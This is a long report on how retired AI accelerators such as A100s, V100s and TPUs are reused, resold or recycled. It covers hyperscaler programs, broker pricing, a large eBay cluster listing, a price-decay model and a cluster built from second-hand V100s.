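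More than 99% of the racks that AWS retired in 2024 went to these hubs, according to TechRadar's *Recycled racks and spare part servers*, and AWS got 13% of its spare parts from its own reuse stock. Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary* measures the program mainly in carbon, reporting that reuse and resale have prevented 225,000 metric tons of emissions since 2020. Daoud (2026), in *Amazon's AWS hardware reuse is measured*, calls the AWS numbers specific, at least compared with those for Amazon's retail business. But nobody outside the company can convert the carbon figure into a number of servers or chips. Amazon has given one count of parts, 23.5 million since 2023, but it combines parts sold with parts recycled, so it doesn't show how many were sold.

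### How many of the parts are accelerators

| Company | Period | Components | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Fiscal 2024 | 3.2 million | Reused inside or outside the company |
| Google | 2024 | 8.8 million | Harvested for reuse or resale |
| Google | 2025 | 7.5 million | Harvested for internal reuse |
| Google | 2025 | 2.6 million | Resold |
| Amazon | Since 2023 | 23.5 million | Recycled or sold |

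These counts combine accelerators with drives, memory modules, cables and many other items. Of the three, only Google gives a separate figure for any type of hardware. That figure is for hard drives, which make up about a third of the 2024 total. Amazon names GPUs as a priority but doesn't say how many it has reused or sold.

Accelerators are probably a very small share of the parts from retired servers. Most servers that reached the end of their lives in 2024 had none, and even in a server built for AI, accelerators are a minority of the removable parts. Nvidia's own A100 server, for example, has eight GPUs, two ordinary processors, at least 16 memory modules, six power supplies, and several drives and network cards, so the GPUs are less than a fifth of the total.

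Microsoft closed its P100 service early in its 2024 fiscal year, so the 3.2 million components may include some P100s. Its V100s and AWS's A100s stayed in service for longer. The published totals therefore describe what the cloud companies did with ordinary servers and perhaps a few early GPUs. They show that these companies have the staff, software and customers to resell millions of pieces of hardware, but not whether the companies will resell A100s and H100s this way.

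### Contracts, loans and data

Some of Microsoft's contracts with manufacturers forbid it to resell certain parts until their warranty support expires. Microsoft can store those parts to sell later or recycle them. The company doesn't say which parts the contracts cover. Server warranties commonly last three to five years, and the big cloud companies have been keeping their accelerators longer than that. If the contracts do cover accelerators, the restriction should matter mainly for chips retired early, which are also the most powerful ones that buyers of used chips could get.

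Many neoclouds borrow to buy their chips, and their loan terms may restrict resale. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines the credit agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale. Such agreements usually let a borrower sell surplus goods in the ordinary course of business without asking the lender, but those of all three companies exclude GPU servers from every such permission. Until they repay the loans, these companies would presumably need the lender's consent to sell their old H100s when a newer chip comes out.

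Cape Fear Advisors thinks few of these companies would want to sell anyway. A hall with power, cooling and network connections is scarcer than the chips in it, so when a contract ends, the operator offers the same machines to another customer. Loose accelerators do trade, but an installed rack is worth more to its owner rented out than sold, as long as customers keep paying enough. The loan terms are also a legal barrier to selling, and would remain one for a while after rents fell.

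Fear of leaking customer data is a poor reason to destroy an accelerator, because a GPU's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. The only permanent storage is a small amount for the chip's own firmware and settings. Drives retain much more, which is a good reason to destroy them, but owners disagree about whether to do so. Google wiped and then reused or resold 3 million drives in a single year, while Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee shredded the drives of Alpine, the storage system of its Summit supercomputer. *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024), from the laboratory's supercomputing center, OLCF, describes the process. Policies that require drives to be destroyed endanger accelerators mainly when an owner sends complete servers for destruction without first removing the GPUs.

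### Chips designed in-house

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium accelerators are much harder to reuse elsewhere than retired Nvidia GPUs. The buyer of a used A100 can find a compatible server from several manufacturers and download the driver and CUDA from Nvidia. A TPU sits on a board and in a rack that Google designed, and it communicates with other TPUs over Google's own network. Google and Amazon publish tools for programming their chips, but wrote them for customers who rent the chips in a working data center. A buyer with one bare board would have to supply the rest of the system.

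Even testing such a chip could be difficult. Amazon's hubs use special rigs to check used Nitro cards, which handle networking and security in AWS servers. Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that designs Trainium, makes both the cards and the rigs, and it receives the test data directly. An ITAD firm without such equipment might not be able to tell which Trainium boards worked, and a part that nobody can test is usually worth little more than its metal. Recyclers also can't easily salvage the memory, because manufacturers bond it into the same package as the processor.

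There is no sign of a regular second-hand trade in data center TPUs or Trainium chips, and neither Google nor Amazon reports selling any used. The two companies will most likely run the chips for as long as they are profitable, keep some as spares and recycle the rest. Because TPUs ship in large numbers, this keeps a large amount of computing power off the resale market. That could change if outside companies owned many TPUs and ran them in their own buildings. They would have the racks and software as well as the chips, and might eventually sell them as complete systems.

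### Enterprises and failing neoclouds

A bank or a drug company that bought a few AI servers has no Circular Center or large fleet that needs spares, and it seldom has customers who would rent an old GPU. Its realistic choices are to hand the machines to an ITAD firm or leave them in a storeroom. Daoud writes that ITAD firms have spent two decades persuading such clients to consider reuse first, because disposal is simpler than finding out whether a machine is still worth something. Clients may be less inclined to dispose of accelerators this way, since each can be worth thousands of dollars. In *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, Vincent (2026) reports that Linda Li, of the disposition firm Re-Teck, thinks owners need to plan the second life of AI hardware before they install it, or they can end up with valuable machines standing idle. Li's firm earns money from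 such planning, but it seems plausible that a company with 40 old GPUs would put off the decision.

When an enterprise sells its accelerators, they probably reach the open market faster than a hyperscaler's, because the enterprise doesn't reuse them internally first and is unlikely to auction them to vetted bidders. However, each enterprise sells only a small number.

A neocloud that loses customers will at first rent its chips for less, much as a healthy one would. But if it can't pay for its building or its power, it is about to lose the hall, and the argument that an installed rack is worth more than loose chips no longer holds. The lenders' ban on sales no longer prevents resale either, because it exists to protect the lender, and a lender facing a default may prefer a quick sale to owning thousands of aging servers. In the United States, a bankruptcy court can also approve the sale of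 assets that secure a loan.

A cloud company's failure doesn't necessarily put its chips on the open market. Another cloud company might buy the whole site and keep running the machines there, which would usually bring in more money than removing them. But if the site has no buyer, or the new owner wants the power for better chips, thousands of accelerators could go on sale together. They could also be newer than anything a hyperscaler was retiring at the time, since a company can fail when its chips are two years old. Tom's Hardware does not identify the original owner of the 9,600 A100s that Core 4 Solutions listed in October 2026. The listing also included 4,200 AMD server processors and offered the equipment in complete racks, so the owner seems to have given up a large installation without removing parts to reuse or sell separately.

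### Public supercomputers

Public laboratories don't rent out their machines for profit, and they replace them on a schedule set largely by public budgets, so they may switch off chips that a cloud company would have kept. They also have to follow rules for disposing of public property, which gives outsiders some chance of finding out what happened to the chips.

According to Route Fifty (2015), a US laboratory replacing a machine usually first tries to trade in the old one with the manufacturer of the new one, which can use the parts as spares for other customers. If that fails, the laboratory reuses what it can in-house, then lists the rest on GSAXcess, a federal clearinghouse for unwanted government property.

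OLCF followed the last part of this procedure with a ten-year-old, six-unit tape library. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration took four of the units through GSAXcess. No other federal agency seemed to want the remaining two, so Oak Ridge found a partnership of private companies that lease and refurbish equipment, and they removed the units at their own expense. An outside dealer therefore got public hardware without a public auction, although Oak Ridge knew who the dealer was.

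The US government auctioned Cheyenne, a supercomputer in Wyoming that ran until the end of 2023, for about $480,000. heise online's *Well-used supercomputer auctioned off for 480,000 US dollars* describes the buyer as unknown and says the machine will probably never run again. Cheyenne had no GPUs, but a similar auction of a GPU supercomputer would sell thousands of accelerators on the open market to a buyer the public might not be able to identify.

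Two large American supercomputers with V100s have shut down. Summit, at Oak Ridge, had 27,648 V100s according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024*, slightly fewer than the 27,756 in the memory-error study. Sierra, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, had 4,320 computing nodes with four V100s each, according to LLNL, or 17,280 in total. Gonsiorowski told Livermore's users in October 2025 that Sierra and two related systems had retired (*LC User Meeting*, 2025). Together, Summit and Sierra held almost 45,000 V100s, or about 5,700 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the computing power of the A100s in the eBay listing.

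Neither laboratory appears to have published what became of the chips. A trade-in is less likely than usual because IBM built both machines and HPE built their successors, Frontier and El Capitan. OLCF's *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020) describes how Oak Ridge recycled Titan, the GPU supercomputer that preceded Summit, after shutting it down in 2019. Sierra ran classified simulations of nuclear weapons, so an ordinary sale of its hardware seems less likely, even if the GPUs kept no data.

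Used V100s of this type do have buyers. The German dealer Gekko Computer's listing *IBM GPU Accelerator Nvidia Tesla V100 32GB HBM2 SXM2 POWER9 AC922 8335* offered a refurbished module for the IBM server line used in Summit and Sierra at 587 euros, and it sold out. At even a tenth of that price, Summit's V100s would have been worth about 1.6 million euros. The listing doesn't show that the stock came from either laboratory. IBM sold the same servers to other customers, and the module has 32 GB of memory, while nearly all the V100s in Summit and Sierra had 16 GB. The dealer also warns that the module works only in the specified servers, which would make it difficult to sell tens of thousands of them at once. Recycling seems the most likely end for most of Sierra's chips. The precedent of Titan suggests the same for Summit's, but their resale value makes that less certain.

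## How brokers and marketplaces sell used accelerators, and at what prices

An owner retiring its accelerators usually sells them all to one firm, which then looks for buyers. That firm may be an IT asset disposition (ITAD) company, a broker, or a reseller that tests what it buys. In 2026, asking prices for a used A100 ranged from about $1,800 to $18,900. Differences in memory size, form factor and whether a server was included explain part of that range. The rest is hard to explain because almost nobody publishes what buyers paid.

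### From equipment list to payment

A sale starts with the owner listing the hardware for a prospective buyer. ServerPartDeals, an American reseller of data center hardware, asks for the GPU models, quantities, memory sizes, form factor, condition and location, then proposes a price and terms. EXIT Technologies, an ITAD firm, promises a very precise quote for servers if the owner supplies model numbers and component details. It bases the resale value of ordinary Supermicro servers mainly on their drives, memory and processors. In a server built for AI, the GPUs are usually worth far more than all those parts combined.

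A quote depends on the accuracy of the seller's equipment list. If some A100s listed as 80 GB turn out to have 40 GB, the price will have to change. Market prices can also change in the weeks before pickup. A fixed-price contract puts that risk on the buyer, but some ITAD firms sell equipment on the owner's behalf and share the proceeds, which leaves most of the risk with the owner.

According to Core 4 Solutions' *Simply Recapture Your IT Hardware Investment Dollars*, a customer selling equipment only has to load it on a pallet and shrink-wrap it. ServerPartDeals offers to collect anywhere in the world and buys GPUs that are still in their servers, so the owner doesn't have to pay staff to pull and pack each one. Contracts differ on when ownership passes, and whoever owns the goods in transit bears the loss if someone drops or steals them. At Core 4's asking price in October 2026, a server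 with eight A100s was worth about $50,000.

Warehouse staff count the items and compare them with the list, ideally by serial number. If GPUs are missing, it can be hard to tell whether they disappeared at the data center, on the road or in the warehouse.

The owner's risk is greatest between delivery and payment. ServerPartDeals pays 24 to 48 hours after verifying the GPUs, so for a while it holds both the chips and the money, and its own staff decide which chips pass. In return, it accepts the risk of units that are dead on arrival, within terms agreed beforehand. A broker who buys and sells "as is" takes on much less of that risk and leaves the rest to the next buyer.

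Data erasure mostly concerns the drives in the servers that held the accelerators. Core 4 wipes drives to US Department of Defense specifications or shreds them, as the customer prefers. Alta Technologies' *Celebrating 31 Years in IT Reuse! (1995-Today)* advertises erasure with a full chain of custody, the record of who held each item and when. If data leaks from a drive, the original owner is still accountable to its customers, whatever the ITAD firm promised.

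The firm then tests and grades the hardware. ServerPartDeals says it checks every GPU's computing performance, memory and behavior under heat. Cao and colleagues, who built their cluster from second-hand V100s, stress-tested the cards themselves, removed the unsuitable ones, and still provided 10% more GPUs than they needed. Stress tests can find cards that already fail under load, but they are a poor guide to how many more years the other cards will last.

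Dealers usually call hardware "used" if they sell it as it came from its last owner, and "refurbished" if someone has tested it and perhaps added a warranty. In *Used GPUs for AI*, Philpot puts the price difference for H100s at 15 to 25 percentage points. If those are percentages of the new price, refurbishing adds $4,500 to $7,500 to the price of a chip that costs $30,000 new. That is a lot for testing and cleaning, so much of it is probably payment for taking on the risk of failure. Philpot is marketing director at Luxor Technology, a Bitcoin-mining company, and the article is partly addressed to miners with GPUs to sell.

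### Warranties

The buyer of a used accelerator can't count on the manufacturer's warranty. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) found that Nvidia publishes no fixed warranty period for its data center GPUs and tells owners to check each unit's coverage through a form. So most buyers depend on whatever warranty the reseller offers.

Resellers' terms vary considerably, sometimes within the same company. Core 4 Solutions' *Meet Core 4* lists a one-year warranty on refurbished hardware with advance replacement, meaning Core 4 ships the replacement before the failed part comes back. But a copy of the company's seller profile, Global From Asia's *Core 4 Solutions, Inc*, lists a 90-day warranty and a restocking fee of up to 35% for returning a working part. The maximum fee on a $59.7 million purchase would be about $21 million, though a buyer at that scale would presumably negotiate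 other terms.

According to IntuitionLabs, most of Alta's listings come with a 90-day warranty, though the company also has a three-year warranty for end users. ServerMonkey, another reseller, gives a one-year warranty on most servers. Neither Alta's three-year warranty nor ServerMonkey's transfers to a later owner, so a chip that is resold twice in a year can arrive without a warranty unless the last seller adds one. Even a valid warranty depends on the reseller having a spare to send, and a small dealer may not have many spare A100s.

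### SXM modules, boards and adapters

Physical form affects the price of a used accelerator almost as much as its speed does. A PCIe card fits any server with a suitable slot and enough power and airflow. An SXM module has connectors on its underside and screws flat onto a baseboard, which Tom's Hardware compares to putting a processor in its socket. According to DEV Community, a site where programmers publish articles, the bare V100 module has no PCIe connector, display output or cooling of its own. The connectors also change between generations. V100 modules mostly use SXM2, A100s use SXM4 and H100s use SXM5, so an old board won't take a newer chip.

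A dealer who receives SXM hardware can sell complete servers, baseboards with eight modules still attached, or single modules. ServerPartDeals buys all of these, as well as servers with some GPUs removed. Complete servers are the easiest for a customer to use. A baseboard suits a customer who owns a matching chassis, and a loose module is mainly useful as a spare part.

Buyers seem to pay more for A100s on PCIe cards, which they can simply plug in, than for SXM4 modules. Philpot found a used Gigabyte baseboard with eight A100s on eBay for about $14,500, or roughly $1,800 per GPU. IntuitionLabs cites a Reddit commenter in August 2026 who had seen single SXM4 A100s for as little as $2,500 because so few people could use them. A seller on the ServeTheHome forum asked $4,500 for a 40 GB A100 PCIe card in April 2025. The comparison is rough because the dates differ.

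For years, people who wanted a single GPU for an ordinary desktop computer had little reason to buy a V100 in the SXM2 format. According to a hobbyists' guide on Rentry, a text-sharing site, adapters that let an SXM2 module plug into a PCIe slot typically cost at least $1,000 on eBay, which cancelled out the savings from buying a cheap module. The guide's main alternative was a salvaged Gigabyte system with room for four V100s.

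Small manufacturers then started selling adapters cheaply. Hackaday's *Getting A Proprietary-Bus GPU Onto PCIe Enables Cheaper Local LLMs, For Now* describes a hobbyist who paid about $100 each for a 16 GB V100 module and an adapter. The PCIe version of the same chip would probably have cost $1,000 or more. DEV Community describes the adapters as widely available on eBay. The buyer still has to supply power and cooling, and a module on a single adapter loses its NVLink connection, which matters only for models too big for one chip.

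Someone building a cluster needs the original kind of board. Cao and colleagues bought second-hand SXM baseboards, each of which links four V100s by NVLink, and put two in each of 16 servers. They paid about $200 per GPU in 2024, or $25,600 of the cluster's total cost of around $32,000. By March 2026 the same 128 GPUs would have cost only $7,680, but the whole cluster would still have cost about $22,000. By subtraction, the cost of everything except the GPUs had risen from about $6,400 to $14,300, which is more than the GPUs themselves would have cost. The totals are rounded, but an increase is plausible because memory prices rose. Philpot also warns that higher memory prices can reduce the savings from buying used servers.

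Adapters could do the same for the A100. The Rentry guide already mentions A100s on eBay with a conversion board attached. An A100 draws more power than a V100 and is harder to cool in a desktop, but a determined hobbyist could manage it. Cheap adapters would let many more people use loose SXM4 modules and would probably raise the modules' price. For now, the shortage of boards probably does more than any vetting by sellers to keep casual buyers away from A100 modules.

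### Who sells to whom

A dealer that sells to regular customers knows the most about its buyers. It will usually know the customer's company, delivery address and payment history, and may have visited the site to install equipment. Alta says it has a network of thousands of buyers. ServerPartDeals says it sells directly to end users and businesses and never to other resellers. That would make it the last seller before the chip is used again, but it has no obvious way to stop a customer from reselling the chip. It also sells through an online store, where it may know only a customer's card number and address.

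Exchanges have begun to compete with these private networks. Compute Exchange opened a hardware marketplace in July 2026. Buyers describe what they want, and the company matches them with suppliers and helps with transport and the transaction. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports the company's claim that requests have ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. A request at the upper end, if it led to a sale, would exceed the 9,600 A100s in Core 4's listing. SiliconANGLE calls the suppliers "qualified" but mentions no equivalent check on buyers.

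Compute Exchange presents itself as neutral between buyers and sellers. Its chief executive, Carmen Li, also founded Silicon Data, which supplies price benchmarks for GPUs. Both companies benefit if people see used accelerators as a standard product with a published price.

Stoa works more like a financial exchange. According to Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, a buyer describes the hardware in ordinary language or attaches an existing quote, an AI system drafts the formal request, and dealers respond with firm prices. When the buyer accepts a price, the trade becomes binding, and Stoa holds the payment until the hardware arrives. The exchange grades hardware A for new, B for refurbished and C for used, and records each stage of the trade from confirmation to inspection and settlement.

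Stoa holds the buyer's payment, which protects an owner that would otherwise ship its GPUs to a reseller and wait for the money. It also protects the buyer, because the seller can't collect the money without shipping the chips. Stoa verifies everyone who trades, but its target customers include brokers, resellers and liquidators, so a verified buyer may be only another dealer. The company advertises verification as protection against traders who don't deliver or don't pay, and a buyer planning to misuse the chips could easily pass such a check.

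An eBay seller typically sees little more about a buyer than an account name, a rating and a delivery address. Individuals also sell single GPUs on ServeTheHome's forum and on Reddit, where buyers judge sellers they don't know mainly by their past trades. All these venues, including Stoa, are part of the open market, because neither the chip's original owner nor Nvidia vets the buyer.

### The 300-rack listing

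Core 4's offer of 9,600 A100s for $59.7 million was unusual for eBay mainly because of its size. ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026) gives the contents of each of the 300 racks:

- Four computing servers, each with eight 40 GB A100 SXM4 modules, two 64-core AMD EPYC Rome processors and 1 TB of memory
- Three management servers, each with two 64-core EPYC processors and 192 GB of memory

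The per-rack counts match the totals in the listing. With four eight-GPU servers in each rack, 300 racks hold 9,600 A100s, and seven servers per rack with two processors each make 4,200 processors. The cluster had about 1.4 petabytes of system memory in addition to the memory on the GPUs.

ServerNews estimates that the A100s are worth about $24 million, or $2,500 each, the processors $3 million and the memory $1.1 million, for a total of $28.1 million. The asking price, which also covered the other hardware, came to about $6,200 per A100. The remaining $31.6 million would have to cover the racks, cooling, power supplies, network cards and Core 4's profit. ServerNews says the price looks justified. The memory estimate may be low, since it works out to less than 80 cents per gigabyte during a memory shortage, but correcting it would account for only part of the $31.6 million.

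The price also looks high next to used H100s. The cluster is equivalent to about 3,030 H100s, so Core 4 was asking roughly $19,700 per H100-equivalent. Philpot puts a used eight-H100 server at $150,000 to $180,000 in early 2026, or $18,750 to $22,500 per GPU. For the same money, a buyer could have got about the same arithmetic speed from H100s, with a smaller electricity bill. The A100s did offer more total memory, and 9,600 of them in one place would have been hard to find elsewhere.

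Core 4 Solutions, an independent reseller with more than 30 years in the business, has offered more than one A100 cluster. Its *240x NVIDIA A100 80GB Liquid OCP Cluster* offers three racks of refurbished, liquid-cooled servers and a fourth rack for cooling and networking, for $2.6 million. That is about $10,800 per A100, though these are the 80 GB version and the servers have newer processors.

None of the press reports identifies the original owner of the 300 racks, which could have been a cloud company, an AI developer or a research center. The racks contain 80 GB A100s, which Nvidia introduced in late 2020, and EPYC Rome processors, which AMD replaced in early 2021, so the owner probably ordered the cluster in 2020 or 2021 and ran it for about five years. Core 4 may not have owned the hardware it advertised, since dealers sometimes list a client's equipment.

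CNews' *На маркетплейсе выставлен на продажу за $60 млн суперкомпьютер для ИИ* (2026) reported that 11 people were watching the $60 million listing and one had put it in a shopping cart. According to PCWPlus' *Közel 20 milliárd forintért vehetsz magadnak 10 ezer Nvidia chipet*, the listing ended on October 28, the day the press noticed it, and nobody could tell whether the cluster had sold or the listing had expired.

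The eBay listing for 9,600 A100s was probably an advertisement. Anyone spending $60 million would surely want to inspect the racks and negotiate first. The shipping options, which Tom's Hardware gives as free ground delivery or $50 for overnight, also suggest that nobody expected a customer to click "buy". If the listing led to a private deal, eBay would have no record of the sale, and the chips could have been sold without any outsider knowing.

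### Conflicting prices for the A100

Dealers give very different prices for an A100. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) put the price at $2,800 to $4,500 in April 2026, while Philpot's range for early 2026 starts at $7,800. The table lists these and other prices. Where the seller offered a system with several GPUs, the figure is the system's price divided by the number of GPUs.

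| Date | Source | What the price covers | Price per A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Cao and colleagues | 40 GB, eBay listings | $1,900 |
| March 2026 | Cao and colleagues | GPU only, memory size not given | $5,800 |
| Early 2026 | Philpot | Board of eight on eBay, memory size not given | $1,800 |
| Early 2026 | Philpot | 40 GB, refurbished | $7,800 |
| Early 2026 | Philpot | 80 GB PCIe card | $18,900 |
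| April 2026 | Standard Mobile Company | Memory size not given | $2,800 to $4,500 |
| August 2026 | IntuitionLabs, citing a Reddit commenter | Used, on eBay | $2,000 to $4,000 |
| July to September 2026 | IntuitionLabs, citing Compute Exchange | 80 GB, used | $7,000 to $9,500 |
| October 2026 | ServerNews | 40 GB SXM4 module, estimate | $2,500 |
| October 2026 | Tom's Hardware, on the eBay listing | 40 GB, with servers | $6,200 |
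| Undated | Stoa | 80 GB, condition not given | $9,490 |
| Undated | Core 4 Solutions | 80 GB, with liquid-cooled servers | $10,800 |

Memory size explains much of the differences among these prices. Every price that is clearly for an 80 GB A100 is $7,000 or more, while most prices for loose 40 GB GPUs are between $1,900 and $4,000. Memory size may also explain why Cao and colleagues give two very different prices for the same month, because their hardware comparison uses the 80 GB version.

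Philpot reports a price of $7,800 for a refurbished 40 GB A100, four times the eBay price from about the same time. A warranty and the PCIe form would raise the price, but probably not that much. More likely, some dealers keep high list prices and discount them heavily for anyone who asks. Philpot concedes that private deals can be much cheaper. IntuitionLabs also gives $7,800, but seems to have taken the number from Philpot's article, so it isn't independent support.

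All of these sources except Cao and colleagues and the press stand to gain from GPU sales or from interest in them. A firm that buys old GPUs may want owners to think prices are about to collapse, while one that sells them may want the opposite. Standard Mobile Company writes that the largest technology companies are retiring GPU clusters barely two years old and flooding the market. That doesn't fit with the AWS chief's statement in February 2026 that his company had never retired an A100 server. Stoa labels the sample quote on its home page as illustrative, and Compute Exchange bases its price ranges on suppliers' quotes and brokers' data, with no record of completed sales.

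Nearly every number in the table is an asking price or an estimate. The best public evidence would be eBay's list of completed sales, but eBay blocked automated access when IntuitionLabs tried to collect it. IntuitionLabs relied instead on forum posts, mostly from technically skilled people selling one or two cards. The only well-documented purchases in these sources are of V100s, an older chip, which Cao and colleagues bought for their own cluster.

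### How the V100 fell to $60

Cao and colleagues paid $215 for each V100 in May 2024 and $170 in July. By March 2026 the same modules cost about $60 in bulk, 99.4% less than the $10,000 launch price they give. At $60 each, the bare chips cost about $475 per H100-equivalent, compared with the roughly $18,500 their paper gives for a used H100.

The $60 price applies only to 16 GB SXM2 modules. In August 2026, IntuitionLabs found people asking $750 to $800 for a V100S, a slightly faster PCIe version with 32 GB. A commenter had seen such cards on eBay for a little over $600, and Chinese suppliers offered them for around $530, including shipping and import duty. A V100 with twice the memory that fits an ordinary slot can therefore cost about ten times as much as a 16 GB SXM2 module. Hobbyists buying a single 16 GB module paid around $100, well above the bulk price.

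### A formula for falling prices

Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to the second-hand prices of both chips. If P₀ is the launch price and t is the number of months since release, the price is

P(t) = P₀ · exp(−(t/τ)^β)

The number τ (tau) is the time it takes for the price to fall to about 37% of its launch level. The exponent β (beta) controls how the monthly percentage drop changes as the chip ages. With β = 1, the percentage stays the same, and with a higher β it grows.

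For the 40 GB A100, the authors take a launch price of $12,000 in May 2020 and get τ = 61.7 months and β = 4.66. In March 2026, after 70 months, the formula gives:

P(70) = 12,000 × exp(−(70 / 61.7)^4.66) = 12,000 × exp(−1.80) ≈ $1,980

That is close to the observed $1,900. With such a high β, the price hardly moves at first and then falls quickly. The A100 loses about 1% of its value a month at three years old but 12% a month by March 2026.

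The same formula gives about $725 for October 2026, after 77 months. ServerNews valued the same kind of module at $2,500 that month, almost three and a half times as much. In August, Reddit users were also quoting about $2,500 for SXM4 modules. Core 4's $6,200 is less comparable because it includes servers, racks and networking, and the 80 GB prices are for a different product. Asking prices tend to exceed sale prices, but the paper's $1,900 also came from eBay listings, so this affects both sides of the comparison. Prices seem to have risen by perhaps 30% since March, whereas the formula predicted a fall of more than 60%.

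The reported fit is almost perfect, but it provides no evidence that prices will keep following the same curve. R², which is 1 when a curve passes exactly through every data point, is 0.9997 for the A100 and 1.000 for the V100. Once the launch price is fixed, the formula still has two adjustable numbers, τ and β, so it can pass exactly through any two later prices as long as they keep falling. Few later prices were available, and there were none from the first three years or so after release, because bulk prices weren't available while the chips were still in large data centers.

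The table shows prices if the A100 formula holds for another two years. The last column assumes that prices fall by a constant 2.6% a month, the rate that also takes the A100 from $12,000 at launch to $1,900 in March 2026.

| Date | Months since release | Formula | Constant monthly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 70 | $1,980 | $1,900 |
| October 2026 | 77 | $725 | $1,580 |
| October 2027 | 89 | $48 | $1,150 |
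| May 2028 | 96 | $5 | $960 |

The constant fall would fit the prices between launch and March 2026 much worse than the paper's curve does. Still, the two agree at both ends of the record but differ by a factor of more than 20 just 19 months after it ends. An A100 for $48, let alone $5, is hard to believe while cloud companies have customers for A100s until 2029.

The research team's own purchases also suggest that the V100 formula (τ = 48.3 months, β = 2.43) is not a good guide to what a V100 cost, despite its R² of 1.000. The formula gives about $715 for May 2024, when the team paid $215, and about $600 for July 2024, when the team paid $170. The team fitted the formula to eBay listings, so the curve may describe asking prices fairly well. If so, bulk buyers were paying less than a third of the asking price.

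A formula based only on age also leaves out demand. At 2026 rents, an A100 bought for $725 would earn back its price in about five weeks of full use, after electricity and space costs. Anyone with an empty SXM4 server would want one at that price, and their bids would push the price up. Demand didn't support the V100's price in the same way because its rent barely covers its running costs.

### Price rises in 2026

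Used accelerator prices can rise as well as fall, as the H100's have. Philpot reports that used and refurbished H100s sold for as much as $50,000 during the mid-2024 shortage, above the $25,000 to $40,000 that retailers charged for new ones, and that prices then fell sharply. According to IntuitionLabs, a Reddit seller offered three unused H100 SXM5 modules at $18,000 each in December 2025. Cao and colleagues used a price of $18,500 for March 2026. By the third quarter, Compute Exchange's range for the used SXM5 version was $22,000 to $27,000, and Stoa was showing $25,860.

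The apparent rise of around a third may reflect the different kinds of seller, since an exchange may always quote more than someone on Reddit. But H100 rents rose by a similar amount over the preceding winter, and owners who can rent out a chip for more have less reason to sell it cheaply, so the rise is easier to believe.

The sharpest increase was in China. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported in June that A100 servers had tripled in price there, to as much as $82,000, after authorities acted against smuggling and a customs freeze cut off supplies. Buyers were also adapting gaming GPUs for AI. If the A100 servers had the usual eight GPUs, the top price works out to about $10,250 per GPU, up from around $3,400 before the crackdown.

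The price difference between countries is much larger for the newest chips. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found sellers asking up to $3.4 million for a server, five to six times the American price. The Chinese price of $82,000 for an A100 server is only about 1.6 times what Core 4 was asking per server in October. A smuggler would make far more per server from new B300s than from old A100s. But B300s are scarce and expensive even in the United States, and a dealer can buy used A100s from many sellers who ask few questions. If the Chinese price held, the 1,200 GPU servers in Core 4's listing would have been worth up to $98 million in China, almost $40 million more than the asking price on eBay.

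## What retired accelerators can still run

The best evidence of what old accelerators can do comes from Cao and colleagues, who ran language models for a year on 128 second-hand V100s, a machine they call a DumpsterCluster. They tested two of Meta's Llama models on it, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The cluster also has enough memory for the leading open-weight model of December 2026, though they didn't test one that large.

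### The build

Each of the cluster's 16 servers has eight V100s, two Intel Xeon processors, 256 GB of ordinary memory and four 100-gigabit network cards that connect it to the other servers. The team paid $32,000 in 2024, roughly the list price of one new H100 at the time. A copy would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026.

The software took more original work than the hardware. The team wrote its own model-serving program, in Rust, because the standard programs divide a model among chips in a way that suits newer GPUs.

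### Splitting a model by layers

A language model passes each token through a series of layers (80 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama). Standard serving programs usually start with tensor parallelism, which splits every layer among the chips. All the chips work on the same token at once, so their memory bandwidths add up. But they have to combine their partial results in every layer before any of them can continue, which requires very fast links between them.

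Cao and colleagues rely mainly on pipeline parallelism, which gives each chip one or more complete layers. The first chip runs its layers, passes the result to the second and starts on the next batch. For one token of the 70-billion-parameter model, that result is 8,192 numbers, or about 16 KB. The team puts the bandwidth needed between chips at 3.125 GB per second. That is about 1% of the V100's NVLink bandwidth and a quarter of the capacity of one 100-gigabit network link, so neighboring layers can sit in different servers.

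This suits old chips for two reasons. Their links to other chips are slow, at 300 GB per second for the V100, compared with 900 for the H100 and 1,800 for the B200. The V100 also gains less from pooling memory bandwidth because its arithmetic is slower relative to its bandwidth. It can do about 139 operations for every byte it reads from memory, compared with about 295 for the H100.

Even small data transfers can waste time if the GPUs have to stop computing to make them. In the team's program, the servers' CPUs move the data instead, and fetch the input for the next step while the GPUs work on the current one.

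A pipeline does little to speed up a single user's answer, however, because each token has to pass through the chips in turn and only one chip works on that answer at a time. V100s reading the 70-billion-parameter model's 140 GB of weights one after another need at least 0.16 seconds per token, so the user gets at most 6.4 tokens per second, however many V100s the owner adds. Eight H100s using tensor parallelism could in principle reach about 190. The old chips are all busy only when many requests move through the pipeline at once, so they suit bulk work better than fast conversation.

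### Throughput against newer chips

The team measured throughput, the total tokens per second across all users. The table covers prompt-heavy requests, with 1,259 input tokens and at most 128 output tokens, and output-heavy requests, with 199 input tokens and up to 1,024 output tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model (8B), it compares one copy running on four V100s with single newer GPUs. For the 70-billion-parameter model (70B), it compares one copy running on 16 V100s with newer eight-GPU systems.

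| Model and work | One V100 copy | 128 V100s | A100 80 GB | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, prompt-heavy | 6,998 | 223,936 | 12,451 | 29,343 | 62,651 |
| 8B, output-heavy | 254 | 8,128 | 5,919 | 11,506 | 26,037 |
| 70B, prompt-heavy | 189 | 1,512 | 8,642 | 19,885 | 37,045 |
| 70B, output-heavy | 317 | 2,536 | 5,366 | 10,372 | 24,695 |

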